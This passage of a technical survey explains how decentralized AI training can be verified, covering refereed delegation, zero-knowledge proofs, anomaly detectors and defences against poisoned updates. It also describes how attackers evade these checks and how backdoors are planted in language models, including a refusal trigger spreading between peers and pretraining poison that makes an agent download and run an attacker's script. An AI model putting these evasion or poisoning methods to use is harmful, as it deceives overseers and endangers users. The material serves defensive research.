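Cosine similarity can be a lenient test, even at a threshold of 0.999. An attacker can still add a vector that is perpendicular to the true gradient and 4.5% as long, which is nearly as large as the worst error that Ma and colleagues measured on their faulty machines.

Small deviations also add up. Over 10,000 steps, honest rounding errors grow to only about 100 times their size in one step, but deliberate deviations of the same size in a constant direction grow to 10,000 times. An auditor could expose them by summing a peer's deviations over many steps, much as momentum exposes deviations hidden in batch noise, but would have to replay many of that peer's steps. Even so, an attacker can deviate far less within a rounding tolerance than within the spread of honest gradients, where Baruch and colleagues hid their backdoor.

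Recent work sets tighter statistical limits for inference (running a finished model). *DiFR* (2025) compares a provider's replies with a replay on a trusted implementation, and reliably detects low-precision versions of the model, errors in sampling and simulated bugs. These are all shortcuts or mistakes. An attacker who knows the threshold and shapes an update to stay within it is harder to detect, and training gives the attacker thousands of attempts whose effects accumulate.

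### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

If a computation is exactly reproducible, a weak computer can settle a dispute between two powerful ones about its result. If two parties start from the same state and end in different ones, there must be a first step where they got different outputs from the same input. At least one of them got that step wrong, and a referee only has to repeat that step. Computer scientists call this refereed delegation. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum worked it out in 2013 for ordinary programs, and Verde, a protocol by Arun and colleagues, adapts it to neural networks.

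A client gives the same job to two or more trainers, specifying the model, the initial weights, the data and the optimizer settings. Each trainer returns a hash of its result. If the hashes differ, a referee looks for the first training step at which the trainers diverged.

Comparing hashes of the model after every step would be simple but slow. Hashing the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-parameter model took about 15 seconds in Arun and colleagues' test. The trainers therefore commit only to occasional checkpoints and add finer ones when there is a dispute. For example, in a run of 8,000 steps with 20 checkpoints per level:

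1. The trainers have committed to a checkpoint every 400 steps. The hashes match up to step 2,800 and differ at step 3,200.
2. Both trainers repeat those 400 steps and send a hash for every 20. The hashes match up to step 2,940 and differ at step 2,960.
3. Both repeat those 20 steps and send a hash for each. The first difference is at step 2,951.

The referee now looks inside that step. Training software represents a step as a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplications, covering the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. For each operation, each trainer records what it is, which other operations it connects to, and hashes of its input and output arrays. Each trainer sends the hashes of these records in a fixed order, and the referee checks that they combine into the checkpoint hash that trainer sent earlier. This prevents either trainer from changing its records during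 the dispute. The referee then finds the first operation on which the records differ, and both trainers reveal their records for it.

The records can differ in three ways:

- If they show a different operation or different connections, one trainer built the wrong graph. The referee knows the model and can see which.
- If they show different inputs, the referee checks where the input came from. A weight must belong to the checkpoint on which both trainers agreed, and only an honest trainer can supply the chain of hashes that links it to that checkpoint. The same test settles disagreements over training data. If the input came from an earlier operation, both trainers have already agreed on that operation's output, so the referee compares the input with it.
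- If only the outputs differ, the referee obtains the inputs, checks them against the agreed hashes and repeats the operation.

Only the last case requires any calculation, and the referee can split a large operation into smaller pieces. In most language models, the pieces of the largest operation need a few dozen megabytes of memory. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

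This search works only if honest trainers get exactly the same results. If rounding made two of them differ in the last digit, their records would diverge at the first large multiplication, long before any sabotage.

The outcome is also good evidence for a group without a trusted referee. If each trainer signs its hashes, anyone can use the signed checkpoint and the record of one operation and its inputs to repeat the calculation and see that the output is wrong. PeerReview's witnesses, by contrast, would have to pass on everything needed to replay a whole step. A trainer that stops answering leaves no such proof, so the group would have to treat it as suspected.

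### What a dispute costs

With 20 checkpoints per level, each trainer repeats less than 6% of the run. In the example, that is 400 + 20 + 1 = 421 of the 8,000 steps, or 5.3%. Using 100 checkpoints per level reduces the share to about 1% but takes five times the storage. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model in 32-bit format take up 32 GB, so 20 checkpoints need 640 GB and 100 need 3.2 TB. Saving the state of Adam, a common optimizer, would triple these figures because it is twice the size of the weights.

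The computational overhead that arises even without a dispute is much larger, because at least two trainers must each do the whole job reproducibly. For Llama-1B on A100s, this takes 2 × 1.67, or 3.3 times the computation of a single ordinary run. On T4s, it takes 9.5 times as much.

Peers in a shared run do not need to duplicate all of the work. Validators can check a random sample of it, as in BTARD, and after an accusation each peer would need to repeat one operation instead of a whole gradient. If peers commit to every update, the group already knows which step is in dispute and only has to search within that step. Searching through checkpoints is needed only for peers that train on their own for many steps before they send anything.

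Reproducibility then becomes the main source of overhead, because a peer cannot know in advance which of its updates somebody will check. If two of 16 peers act as validators, 87.5% of the group's computing power is left for training before counting this overhead. If RepOps makes every peer's work take 67% longer, the share falls to 52%. With the 8.2% overhead that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured on identical GPUs, the share would be 81%.

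### When every trainer lies

If at least one trainer is honest, the referee always accepts that trainer's result and proves all the others wrong. An honest majority is not necessary, just as PeerReview needs only one correct witness for each peer.

If all k trainers lie and give different results, the referee exposes k − 1 of them but accepts the last one's wrong result. If they all return the same wrong result, there is no dispute to expose them. Choosing trainers at random makes this unlikely but not negligible. When 20% of a large group is faulty, two randomly chosen trainers are both faulty 4% of the time, and three are all faulty 0.8% of the time. Arun and colleagues warn that trainers who rent machines from the same data centre may also share faults. Like collusion, a bug in software that all the trainers use can make them return the same wrong result.

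Requiring one party to be honest may be stricter than necessary. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies how two competing parties can help someone judge which of two models is better. It observes that such protocols often seem to work when both parties are merely selfish, as long as their goals are opposed. The evidence comes partly from commercial systems that pay for truthful answers. Deposits and fines can create this opposition, but if one attacker controls both parties, neither has a reason to expose the other.

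As under PeerReview, an honest trainer with an intermittently faulty chip cannot clear itself by getting the right result later. But by repeating the disputed steps, the trainer learns that its hardware is unreliable, which it might otherwise never have noticed.

### Proofs of learning

Some older methods try to avoid the need for a second trainer. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves checkpoints during the run and gives them to a verifier. The verifier repeats only the segments in which the weights changed most, assuming that genuine training changes them in small steps. Proof-of-Training-Data, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, relies on the fact that a model briefly memorizes the data it was just trained on. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint performs unusually well on the data that the trainer claims to have used immediately before it.

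Arun and colleagues consider both methods too weak for anything valuable, and cite the practical attacks in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2023). Because the verifier selects the segments with the largest changes, a trainer can compute a few large changes honestly and spread the forged ones over many small steps, which the verifier will never select. Random selection, as in SciCheck, prevents this, but the verifier must still repeat a segment exactly or set a tolerance.

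### Zero-knowledge proofs

A peer can attach a zero-knowledge proof, which is a short proof that it carried out a specified computation. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the work or seeing the peer's private inputs. This method requires neither a second trainer nor an honest referee, and the proof holds even if every other peer is dishonest.

According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the prover in most such systems commits to the weights and all intermediate results, and expresses the computation as equations over a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a large prime. Arithmetic in a finite field is exact, so the order of additions does not affect the result.

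A matrix multiplication can be restated as a claim that a sum of 2ⁿ terms equals some value v. A method called sumcheck reduces this claim in n rounds, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. In each round, the prover sends a degree-2 polynomial that describes the sum as a function of one variable. The verifier picks a random value for that variable, which leaves a claim about a sum half as long. A prover with a false claim has to send a false polynomial in some round, and two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points. In a field of about 2²⁵⁶ elements, the verifier's random point will practically never be one of them. For functions that do not reduce to additions and multiplications, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

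Training is harder to prove than inference because the backward pass adds operations. Researchers have therefore concentrated on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves the forward pass, backward pass and update of one LoRA training step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also combines the proofs of many steps into one, so a laptop can check 10,000 steps in 0.13 seconds. Proving those steps, at 16.8 seconds each, would take almost two days.

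Arun and colleagues argued in February 2025 that a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. They cited a time of about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a network with 125 million parameters. That figure comes from *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), where the network was an image classifier with 10 million parameters, trained on 16 images at a time. The preprint of that paper gives 22 minutes per step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also gives 15 minutes, but for the correct network. Proofs of full training were therefore even further from practical use than Arun and colleagues suggested.

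The newest measurements for training are from November 2026, when Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA themselves on an A100. The VeriLoRA figures in the table are theirs.

| System | One step of | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Full training, 10 million parameters, 16 images | 22 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| *VeriLoRA* | LoRA, 7 billion parameters, 64 tokens | 38 seconds | 12 seconds |
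| *VeriLoRA* | LoRA, 7 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | 253 seconds | 40 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA, 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds | 0.008 seconds |

Xia and colleagues put VeriLoRA's proving time at 5,000 to 11,100 times that of an ordinary step, while its developers report about 1,000 times. The ratio of 11,100 is hard to believe because it implies that an ordinary step with 2,048 tokens takes 0.023 seconds. Passing that many tokens forwards and backwards through 7 billion parameters takes about 5.7 × 10¹³ operations, and an A100 at its peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need at least 0.18 seconds. The true ratio is therefore probably below 1,400. Proving every update would still be far too slow, and full training would be worse. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 500,000 times.

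Proving inference now takes much less computation than it used to. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given reply. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of about 72 times per GPU on average and 94 times under the heaviest load. This is over a hundred times lower than Arun and colleagues' figure from less than two years before. The test model, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. One H100 proved about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 MB and took 17 seconds to check.

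Part of the saving will not carry over to training. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to a model's weights and can then reuse that commitment for about 16 million requests, but full training changes the weights at every step. Decentralized reinforcement learning, where peers exchange written answers, is a more promising use. A proof that an answer came from the shared model would have ruled out the handwritten answers in Blagoev and colleagues' attack. But the shared model also changes after each round, so the group would need a much faster way to commit to it.

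A group could also ask for a proof only when somebody disputes a step. Even if proving a step takes 10,000 times as much computation as running it, proving one step in 10,000 only doubles the run's total computation. The larger obstacle is that these systems prove a version of the computation that uses rounded whole numbers instead of floating-point ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that this is not the computation the GPU performed. A peer that trained in the usual way and committed to the result could not use such a proof to defend it.

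Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving the actual floating-point work, but only at randomly chosen steps. The trainer would publish hashes of six arrays per layer at every step and keep recent copies of the weights. When challenged, it would repeat the step and prove that randomly selected entries follow from the committed inputs. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, not counting the proofs, and that a prototype would take about three years to build. Their design needs a device on the network to confirm that the hashes belong to real traffic. In a shared run, signed messages held by other peers might replace that device.

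Liang and colleagues test the finished model instead of checking how it was trained. The trainer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model does on them. Proving the main operations for a 13-billion-parameter model and a text of 512 tokens took 131 seconds, and this time does not depend on how long the model was trained. The proof can show that a model is bad, but it cannot identify the peer responsible, and it will miss a backdoor unless the auditor's texts happen to include the trigger.

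Errors in the software can undermine any of these proofs. Xia and colleagues found that one public version of a prover for language models still accepted a proof after they altered the model's weights. Anthropic's team has machine-checked proofs that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match.

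### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program even from the machine's owner. It signs a statement of which code it ran, and other peers can check the signature. The computation runs at close to normal speed and needs no second trainer.

Trusted hardware can also be used to settle disputes. Xia and colleagues describe a system that commits to the values passed between blocks of a model during fine-tuning, then recomputes randomly chosen blocks in trusted hardware. Training took 11–36% longer with this system. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the records took up 179 to 304 GB per 2,048 training examples, which would be a burden for most volunteers.

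All peers have to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a handful of companies make such hardware, and estimate that chips designed specifically for verification would take six to ten years to arrive. A signed statement also covers only which program ran. If the chip makes an undetected error, it will sign the wrong result, and only repeating the computation on other hardware will reveal the error.

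## Screening contributions without repeating the work

Recomputation shows whether a peer did the prescribed work, but it takes computing power away from training and requires access to the peer's data. A group can instead check whether a contribution looks as expected, given the peer's earlier updates, what other peers send, or how the resulting model behaves. These checks usually take much less computation, but they flag some honest contributions that are unusual and miss some harmful ones that look normal.

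### Predicting a peer's next update

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, described an early check of this kind for federated learning. An honest peer's data stay the same, so when the shared model changes a little, the peer's gradient should change in a predictable way:

predicted update = previous update + H · (θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

The Hessian H describes how the gradient changes with the parameters. The server estimates one H for all peers from recent changes in the model and in the combined updates. A peer's suspicion score is the distance between its predicted and actual updates, averaged over several steps. If the scores fall into more than one cluster, the server splits the peers into two groups, removes the group with the higher scores and restarts training.

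The method detected attackers accurately in Zhang and colleagues' own tests on three datasets. Two years later, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that it often failed, because honest peers with different data send different updates. The shared H probably contributes to this, because it fits peers with unusual data poorly. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) adds that existing detectors often flag honest peers, especially when some attackers sabotage the model while others plant backdoors. The prediction also fits any peer that follows the algorithm on a fixed set of poisoned data, because its gradients are as consistent as an honest peer's.

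### Moving averages between pipeline stages

SENTINEL, the method of Dolatabadi and colleagues, applies a similar idea to pipelines. Trusted verifiers between the stages see all the activations going forward and all the gradients coming back. Because the peers in a stage process different batches, the verifier compares each output with a moving average for the stage:

m ← β · m + (1 − β) · (average of the outputs that passed the check)

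The average covers roughly the last ten steps for activations (β = 0.9) and the last five for gradients (β = 0.8). The screening needs these earlier steps to avoid flagging honest peers. In a test where attackers sent old activations, a version that used only the current step's average caught every attacker, but more than three quarters of the peers it flagged were honest.

The verifier measures four distances between an output and the moving average, since different attacks show up in different ones:

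- the mean absolute difference between corresponding numbers
- the squared difference after rescaling both to the same mean and spread
- the share of numbers whose sign differs
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both onto random directions and compares how the resulting values are distributed

It flags an output if any of these distances is too far from its recent median:

|distance − median| ≥ k · (q₃ − q₁)

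where q₁ and q₃ are the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of recent values. For example, if the quartiles are 0.9 and 1.1, the median is 1.0 and k is 1.5, the verifier flags distances below 0.7 or above 1.3. It adjusts k during training to keep the rate of false alarms near a chosen target.

A peer is banned after five violations, or at once if a deviation is more than a hundred times the threshold. After 100 clean steps in a row, the verifier removes one violation from the peer's count. This leniency only helps if false alarms are rare. An honest peer with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step would have only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one, so its violations could build up over a long run. The main tests targeted much lower false-alarm rates of 0.01% for activations and 0.1% for gradients.

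### How one bad signal incriminates honest peers

If a peer in stage 3 sends a corrupted activation, the peer in stage 4 computes correctly on a wrong input, so its output looks wrong too, as do the outputs of stages 5 and 6. Without a correction, the verifiers would count violations against the honest peers in these later stages.

In SENTINEL, the verifier that flags the stage 3 peer therefore notifies the verifiers at later stages. They label any anomalies in that batch "tainted by upstream" and leave them out of their averages and violation counts. During the backward pass, the verifiers replace the affected gradients with the stored average, so training continues and the attacker notices nothing. A corrupted gradient causes the same problem for earlier stages, and the verifiers handle it the same way.

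The correction fails if the error crosses the threshold only at a later stage, because no verifier has flagged the peer that caused it. Random routing makes this worse. In SWARM, a system for volunteer training, each batch goes to whichever peer in the next stage is free, so an undetected attacker can reach every peer in that stage and distort every verifier's average. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that the verifiers could then flag all the honest peers in a stage, and leave the problem to future work.

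### Which attacks SENTINEL detects

The main tests trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 peers, arranged in 16 stages of eight. The table shows results for some of the attacks, with a quarter of the peers in each attacked stage malicious. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged peers that were malicious, with recall, the share of malicious peers that the verifiers flagged:

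F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Without an attack, the final validation loss was 3.82.

| What the attacker sends | F1 score | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations: all zeros | 100% | 3.809 | 11.761 |
| Activations: from 100 steps earlier | 94.1% | 3.841 | 7.675 |
| Activations: with added noise | 88.0% | 3.830 | 3.892 |
| Gradients: from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.826 | 10.157 |
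| Gradients: noise shaped to look normal | 88.4% | 3.943 | 4.176 |
| Gradients: all signs reversed | 0% | 3.893 | 3.893 |
| Gradients: 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.990 | 3.982 |

SENTINEL stopped all the attacks that would have ruined the model, most of them within about 15 steps. It missed the reversed gradients completely, probably because gradients from different batches have so little in common that a reversed one is about as far from the average as a true one.

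Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks weak enough to escape detection do little harm, and prove that the error these attacks cause is at most proportional to the detection threshold. The harm is still not negligible. A loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 raises the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly it predicts text, by nearly a fifth.

In a harder test, three of the eight peers in each attacked stage were malicious and used a mixture of attacks. On one dataset, precision was 83.7% and recall was 92.3%, which means SENTINEL caught 36 of the 39 attackers and also flagged seven honest peers.

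The largest model had 4 billion parameters and ran on 176 peers. SENTINEL's F1 score in that test was 79.6%, mainly because it missed nearly a third of the attackers, and the model's final loss was 0.05 higher than without an attack. In the test with the most peers, where 256 trained the 0.6-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL caught only a quarter of the attackers who added noise to activations. With a 1.2-billion-parameter model, it caught every peer that sent old activations, but five of every eight peers it flagged were honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues had not tuned the settings much for these larger tests.

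Having a second peer repeat all the work would catch all these attacks but halve the training speed, from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens per second in their comparison. The verifiers need only ordinary processors, and renting a machine for each would cost about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a peer with a GPU.

To keep the overhead this low, the group has to trust the verifiers and the peers in the first and last stages, where an attacker could change the training text or the loss directly. The honest warm-up period lasted 1,000 steps in the tests.

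Screening requires that fewer than half the peers in each stage be faulty. If a verifier flags more than half of a stage at once, it treats this as a change in the model and drops the flags. The tests fixed the number of attackers per stage, but random assignment would not spread them so evenly. If a quarter of a large pool is faulty and peers are randomly assigned to 13 stages that are open to attack, with eight peers in each, the chance that at least one stage lacks an honest majority is about 79%. Larger stages would reduce this risk.

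SENTINEL is designed to detect disruption and leaves backdoors out of scope. Nobody has shown that it would detect an attack like the pipeline backdoor on Llama 3.2, which hardly changed the validation loss.

### Backdoors that honest peers pass on

When peers exchange models directly with their neighbours, a backdoor can spread through honest peers. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) connected each of 16 peers to three neighbours. In each of 24 rounds, the peers trained small LoRA adapters on their own data, exchanged them and averaged what they received. One attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic".

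The honest peers never trained on a poisoned example, but they picked up part of the backdoor through averaging and passed it on in the next round. For about 12 rounds, they behaved almost as if there were no attacker. By the end, the worst-affected honest peer refused 78% of requests containing the trigger, compared with 5% in a run without an attacker. The attacker's direct neighbours refused 48% to 63% of such requests on average, depending on the model and dataset.

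A peer that receives only three adapters has little basis for deciding which one is unusual. Biswas and colleagues adapted AlignIns, a detector designed for a central server, to this setting. It rejected more than a third of the honest peers' adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. Their own method, CHORUS, instead has the receiver test how each adapter responds to prompts.

### Two behavioural tests and a vote

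CHORUS first tests how readily an adapter learns to refuse from examples. The receiver writes a prompt with three examples. Two are ordinary, and the other pairs a request containing an arbitrary word, such as "Placid", with a refusal. The prompt ends with a new request containing the same word. A model with a refusal backdoor copies the refusal much more readily than a clean model does, even though "Placid" is not the attacker's trigger. The receiver tries 30 such prompts and flags the adapter if it refuses more than 25% of them. All the peers that received the adapter then share their scores, and a strict majority can reject it.

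This test weakens over time. The attacker's average score fell from 93% in round 3 to 47% in round 24, probably because an adapter that has memorized its trigger is less influenced by examples.

The other test looks for the memorized refusal itself. The receiver replaces the refusal in the example with a helpful answer, so any refusal that still appears must come from the adapter's weights. The receivers pool the phrases that keep recurring. For each phrase y, a receiver measures how much more likely an adapter θ is to produce it after seeing it in an example:

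Δ(θ, y) = average of [log-probability of y with the example − log-probability without it]

Δ is the change in a phrase's log-probability per token. It is large for a clean adapter, which becomes much more likely to produce the phrase, and small for a backdoored one, which already produces it readily. The receiver divides the sender's Δ by that of its own adapter and rejects the sender if the ratio is below 0.1. In one case, the receiver's Δ was 1.07 and the attacker's was −0.08, a ratio of −0.07. The receiver leaves out phrases that any chatbot uses, such as "Here is a", because its own adapter's Δ is also small for them. In this test, receivers exchange phrases but not verdicts, so a malicious receiver cannot decide the outcome for others.

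A peer stops using a neighbour's adapters after two rejections in a row. After further rejections it ejects the neighbour, but it checks the neighbour again every ten rounds so that an honest one can return.

Across two models and two datasets, CHORUS detected every adapter the attacker sent. The attacker's neighbours refused at most 2.2% of triggered requests, about the same as when they were told who the attacker was. Used alone, the tests missed 10% and 8% of the attacker's adapters in the main setting.

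CHORUS also rejected between 0.1% and 4.7% of honest adapters. Each run involved 1,008 decisions about honest adapters and only 72 about the attacker's, so a rate of 4.7% means about 47 wrong rejections and 72 correct ones. These errors did little damage to the models, but a group that punished every rejection would often punish an honest peer.

CHORUS works without access to anyone's training data. The exchanged scores and phrases add only 404 bytes to each adapter of about 80 megabytes, but generating the test answers made the whole process take 3.0 to 4.1 times as long.

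Biswas and colleagues also tried an attacker that trained its adapter to pass the refusal test. By round 15 all three receivers scored it below the threshold, but the phrase test still rejected it. They did not try one that trained against the phrase test. They also studied only backdoors that cause refusals, which CHORUS recognizes with a list of 18 phrases. Both tests would have little to detect in a backdoor that inserted insecure code with different wording each time. The vote also requires an honest majority among every peer's neighbours, so with three neighbours at most one may be malicious.

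### Checking written answers

In decentralized reinforcement learning, peers can read each other's contributions, but harmful ones are still hard to filter out. Blagoev and colleagues tested four attacks. The most successful inserted the phrase "All hail to the thief", which spread to nearly all of the honest models' answers. In another, the attacker's solutions stated that 2 + 2 = 5, and the honest models eventually did the same in about 90% of relevant answers. A third attack, on programming tasks, got honest models to import the attacker's software library in more than half their answers. The last more than doubled the length of honest models' answers, which would make the finished model more expensive to run.

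Rejecting answers with unusually high scores would be a poor defence, because it would also discard the rare correct answers that the models need to learn from early in training.

If all peers hold the same model, they can check whether it could have generated an answer. The receiver runs the whole answer through the model once, which is much faster than generating it word by word, and looks up the probability of each token. Peers in these experiments had to choose every token from the model's 50 most likely ones, so a token outside the top 50 breaks the rule. This check stopped the inserted phrase and the software library. It did not stop the false equation, probably because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". It also did not stop the overlong answers, because the attacker had used the shared model to generate 80 answers to each question and submitted the longest correct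 one.

Peers with different models cannot use this check, so Blagoev and colleagues also tried a separate language model as a judge. An answer that the judge rejects gets a score of zero. They measured how often different judges from the Qwen 2.5 family accepted poisoned answers and correct reference solutions:

| Judge | Accepts false equations | Accepts inserted phrase | Accepts honest answers |
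|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 14 billion parameters | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14 billion, without written reasoning | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| 32 billion parameters | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

Only the 14-billion-parameter judge reliably detected the inserted phrase, but it also rejected a quarter of the honest answers. The largest judge tended to ignore the phrase because the mathematics was right. When the models in training acted as their own judges, they eventually accepted every answer, because they received no reward for rejecting poisoned ones.

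In training, the 14-billion-parameter judge stopped the inserted phrase and the software library. The false equation spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it. Only the overlong answers got past both the probability check and the judge. A length limit would help, but some honest answers also need to be long. The judge had more than nine times as many parameters as the models being trained, so checking an answer probably took more computation than writing it.

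These attackers were not trying to evade either defence. Blagoev and colleagues expect that some could get past the judge by adding text that manipulates it. For peers with identical models, they suggest a stricter check in which generation is exactly reproducible and the random seed is published, so that others can regenerate each answer. The group would also have to assign the seeds, because a peer that chose its own could still try 80 of them and submit the longest answer.

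### Suspicion and proof

PeerReview exposes a peer only when the peer's own signed messages contradict each other or differ from what the prescribed software would have sent. A high suspicion score is much weaker evidence because it shows only that a contribution was unusual. The chance that the sender is faulty depends on how often honest contributions look equally unusual.

Signed logs do not remove this uncertainty. If SENTINEL's verifiers signed and published every signal, average and threshold, anyone could recompute the distances and confirm that the verifiers had followed their own rules, but not that the flagged peer had miscalculated. In the test with mixed attacks, such a log would have supported the cases against the seven honest peers as strongly as those against the 36 attackers. If an undetected attacker had distorted the average, recomputing the distances from the log would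 reproduce the resulting false accusations.

A signed adapter is somewhat better evidence, because others can repeat CHORUS's tests on it. The tests can show that the adapter contains a backdoor, but not that its sender planted it, because an honest peer might have absorbed the backdoor from a neighbour.

The probability check comes closest to proof. If a peer signs an answer and everyone holds the same model, anyone can confirm that a token was far outside the top 50 and that the peer therefore broke the sampling rule. Rounding differences matter only for tokens close to the limit. A poisoned answer can still pass, as the false equations did.

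A group can also use suspicion to decide whose work to replay. In a pipeline, replaying the work would clear an honest peer that the verifiers had flagged. A peer that trained its adapter on private data cannot clear itself this way, because the rest of the group doesn't have the data needed to replay its work.

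## Poisoned data and private updates

Even with full access to a peer's private data, replay shows only whether the peer computed correctly. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. If the station's software works as prescribed and its log is intact, an audit finds nothing wrong. Detecting the false report takes outside information, such as readings from nearby stations or a satellite image. A peer that computes the correct gradient on poisoned examples also passes an audit, and for private data such as hospital records there may be no second source to compare with.

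Haeberlen and colleagues also distinguish the letter of a protocol from its spirit. Their toy protocol for sharing storage can deadlock, with peers waiting for each other forever even though all of them follow the rules. Audits don't prevent this. But if the designers add a rule that prevents deadlocks, only a peer that breaks it can cause one, and an audit will find that peer. A training group can likewise turn some of its wishes about data into rules. How many it can turn into rules depends on whether the data are public and, if not, whether peers have committed to them.

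### Which data an audit can check

If the data are public and a shared seed assigns each peer its batch, as in BTARD, replay exposes any peer that trains on other examples. However, replay does not detect poison planted in the dataset before the run. The seed will assign the poisoned documents to honest peers, their validators will compute the same harmful gradient, and the hashes will match. The culprit may only have edited a web page and never joined the run.

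A peer can lock in its private data in advance by publishing a signed commitment to every example, for instance as the root of a Merkle tree. Plain hashes could expose the data. If a record contained only a patient's blood group, anyone could hash the few possible values and see which one matched. The peer therefore computes each commitment c = Com(v, r) from the record v and a secret random number r. According to *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021), the commitment must be hiding, so that c reveals nothing about v, and binding, so that the peer cannot find a different v and r that give the same c.

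Once the peer has committed, a shared random draw picks the examples for each batch. In an audit, the peer reveals v and r for those examples, and the auditor checks them against the root and repeats the computation. An attacker can still commit to poisoned data, but has to choose it before seeing how training goes. This limits the attacker to the weaker of the two types that Boudou and colleagues compared.

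Finding an auditor is difficult when the training data is private. Every peer can trust PeerReview's evidence because each can repeat the check, but a hospital cannot show its records to every peer. If it shows them to one approved auditor, the others have to trust that auditor. A zero-knowledge proof of the training step would let peers check it without seeing the records, but such proofs are still far too slow to produce for every update.

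Without a commitment, a peer can send an update first and look for data to justify it afterwards. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and predicts θx for an input x. If the correct answer is y and the loss is ½(θx − y)², the gradient is

(θx − y) · x

If θ is 2 and the peer has sent −100, it can claim that its batch was the single example x = 10, y = 30, because (20 − 30) · 10 = −100. An auditor who repeats the computation gets the same number. In a network with millions of parameters, an arbitrary vector may not be the gradient of any plausible batch, so a peer that sent random noise could have trouble finding a batch to match it. An attacker can avoid this problem by first making up new poisoned examples at each step, then computing their gradient correctly and presenting the examples if anyone asks.

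### How little poison is enough

A single peer supplies only a small share of the training text, but that may be enough to poison the model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the share of poisoned text hardly matters. They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document combined the beginning of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on about 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

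For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that ended in a trigger, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

Assumptions about the share of faulty peers are therefore a poor guide to this threat. If 100 peers supplied equal amounts of the text for the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned documents would make up only 0.016% of one peer's text, even if they all came from that peer. An auditor reading that peer's documents at random would need to read about 18,500 for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one, assuming all documents are about equally long. A filter could find gibberish much faster, but an attacker can also write poisoned documents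 in normal prose.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for a more dangerous backdoor. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that carry out commands on a user's computer. The poisoned documents looked like forum answers, manuals or change logs, and mentioned in passing that a certain trigger calls for a certain command. The command downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. All later training used clean data.

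When poison made up 0.1% of the text and the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", the largest agent issued the command for 92.7% of triggered requests, the middle one for 51.9%, and the smallest for 13.1%. Hu and colleagues counted a request if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, which is a generous measure for the attacker. The largest model scored 58.5% on general tests with the poison and 58.3% without it, so such tests would not have raised suspicion.

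An attack of this strength took roughly 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the text, which is far more than 250. Hu and colleagues tested smaller amounts only with a rare string of symbols as the trigger, which works less well. In one run, cutting the poison from 0.1% of the text to 2,500 documents reduced the success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%. An intermediate amount gave 0.8%, so the lowest figures are mostly noise around a small effect. The near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found may hold only for simple behaviour such as producing gibberish. They also did not test whether their backdoors survive later training. A related backdoor slowly weakened during continued training on clean text.

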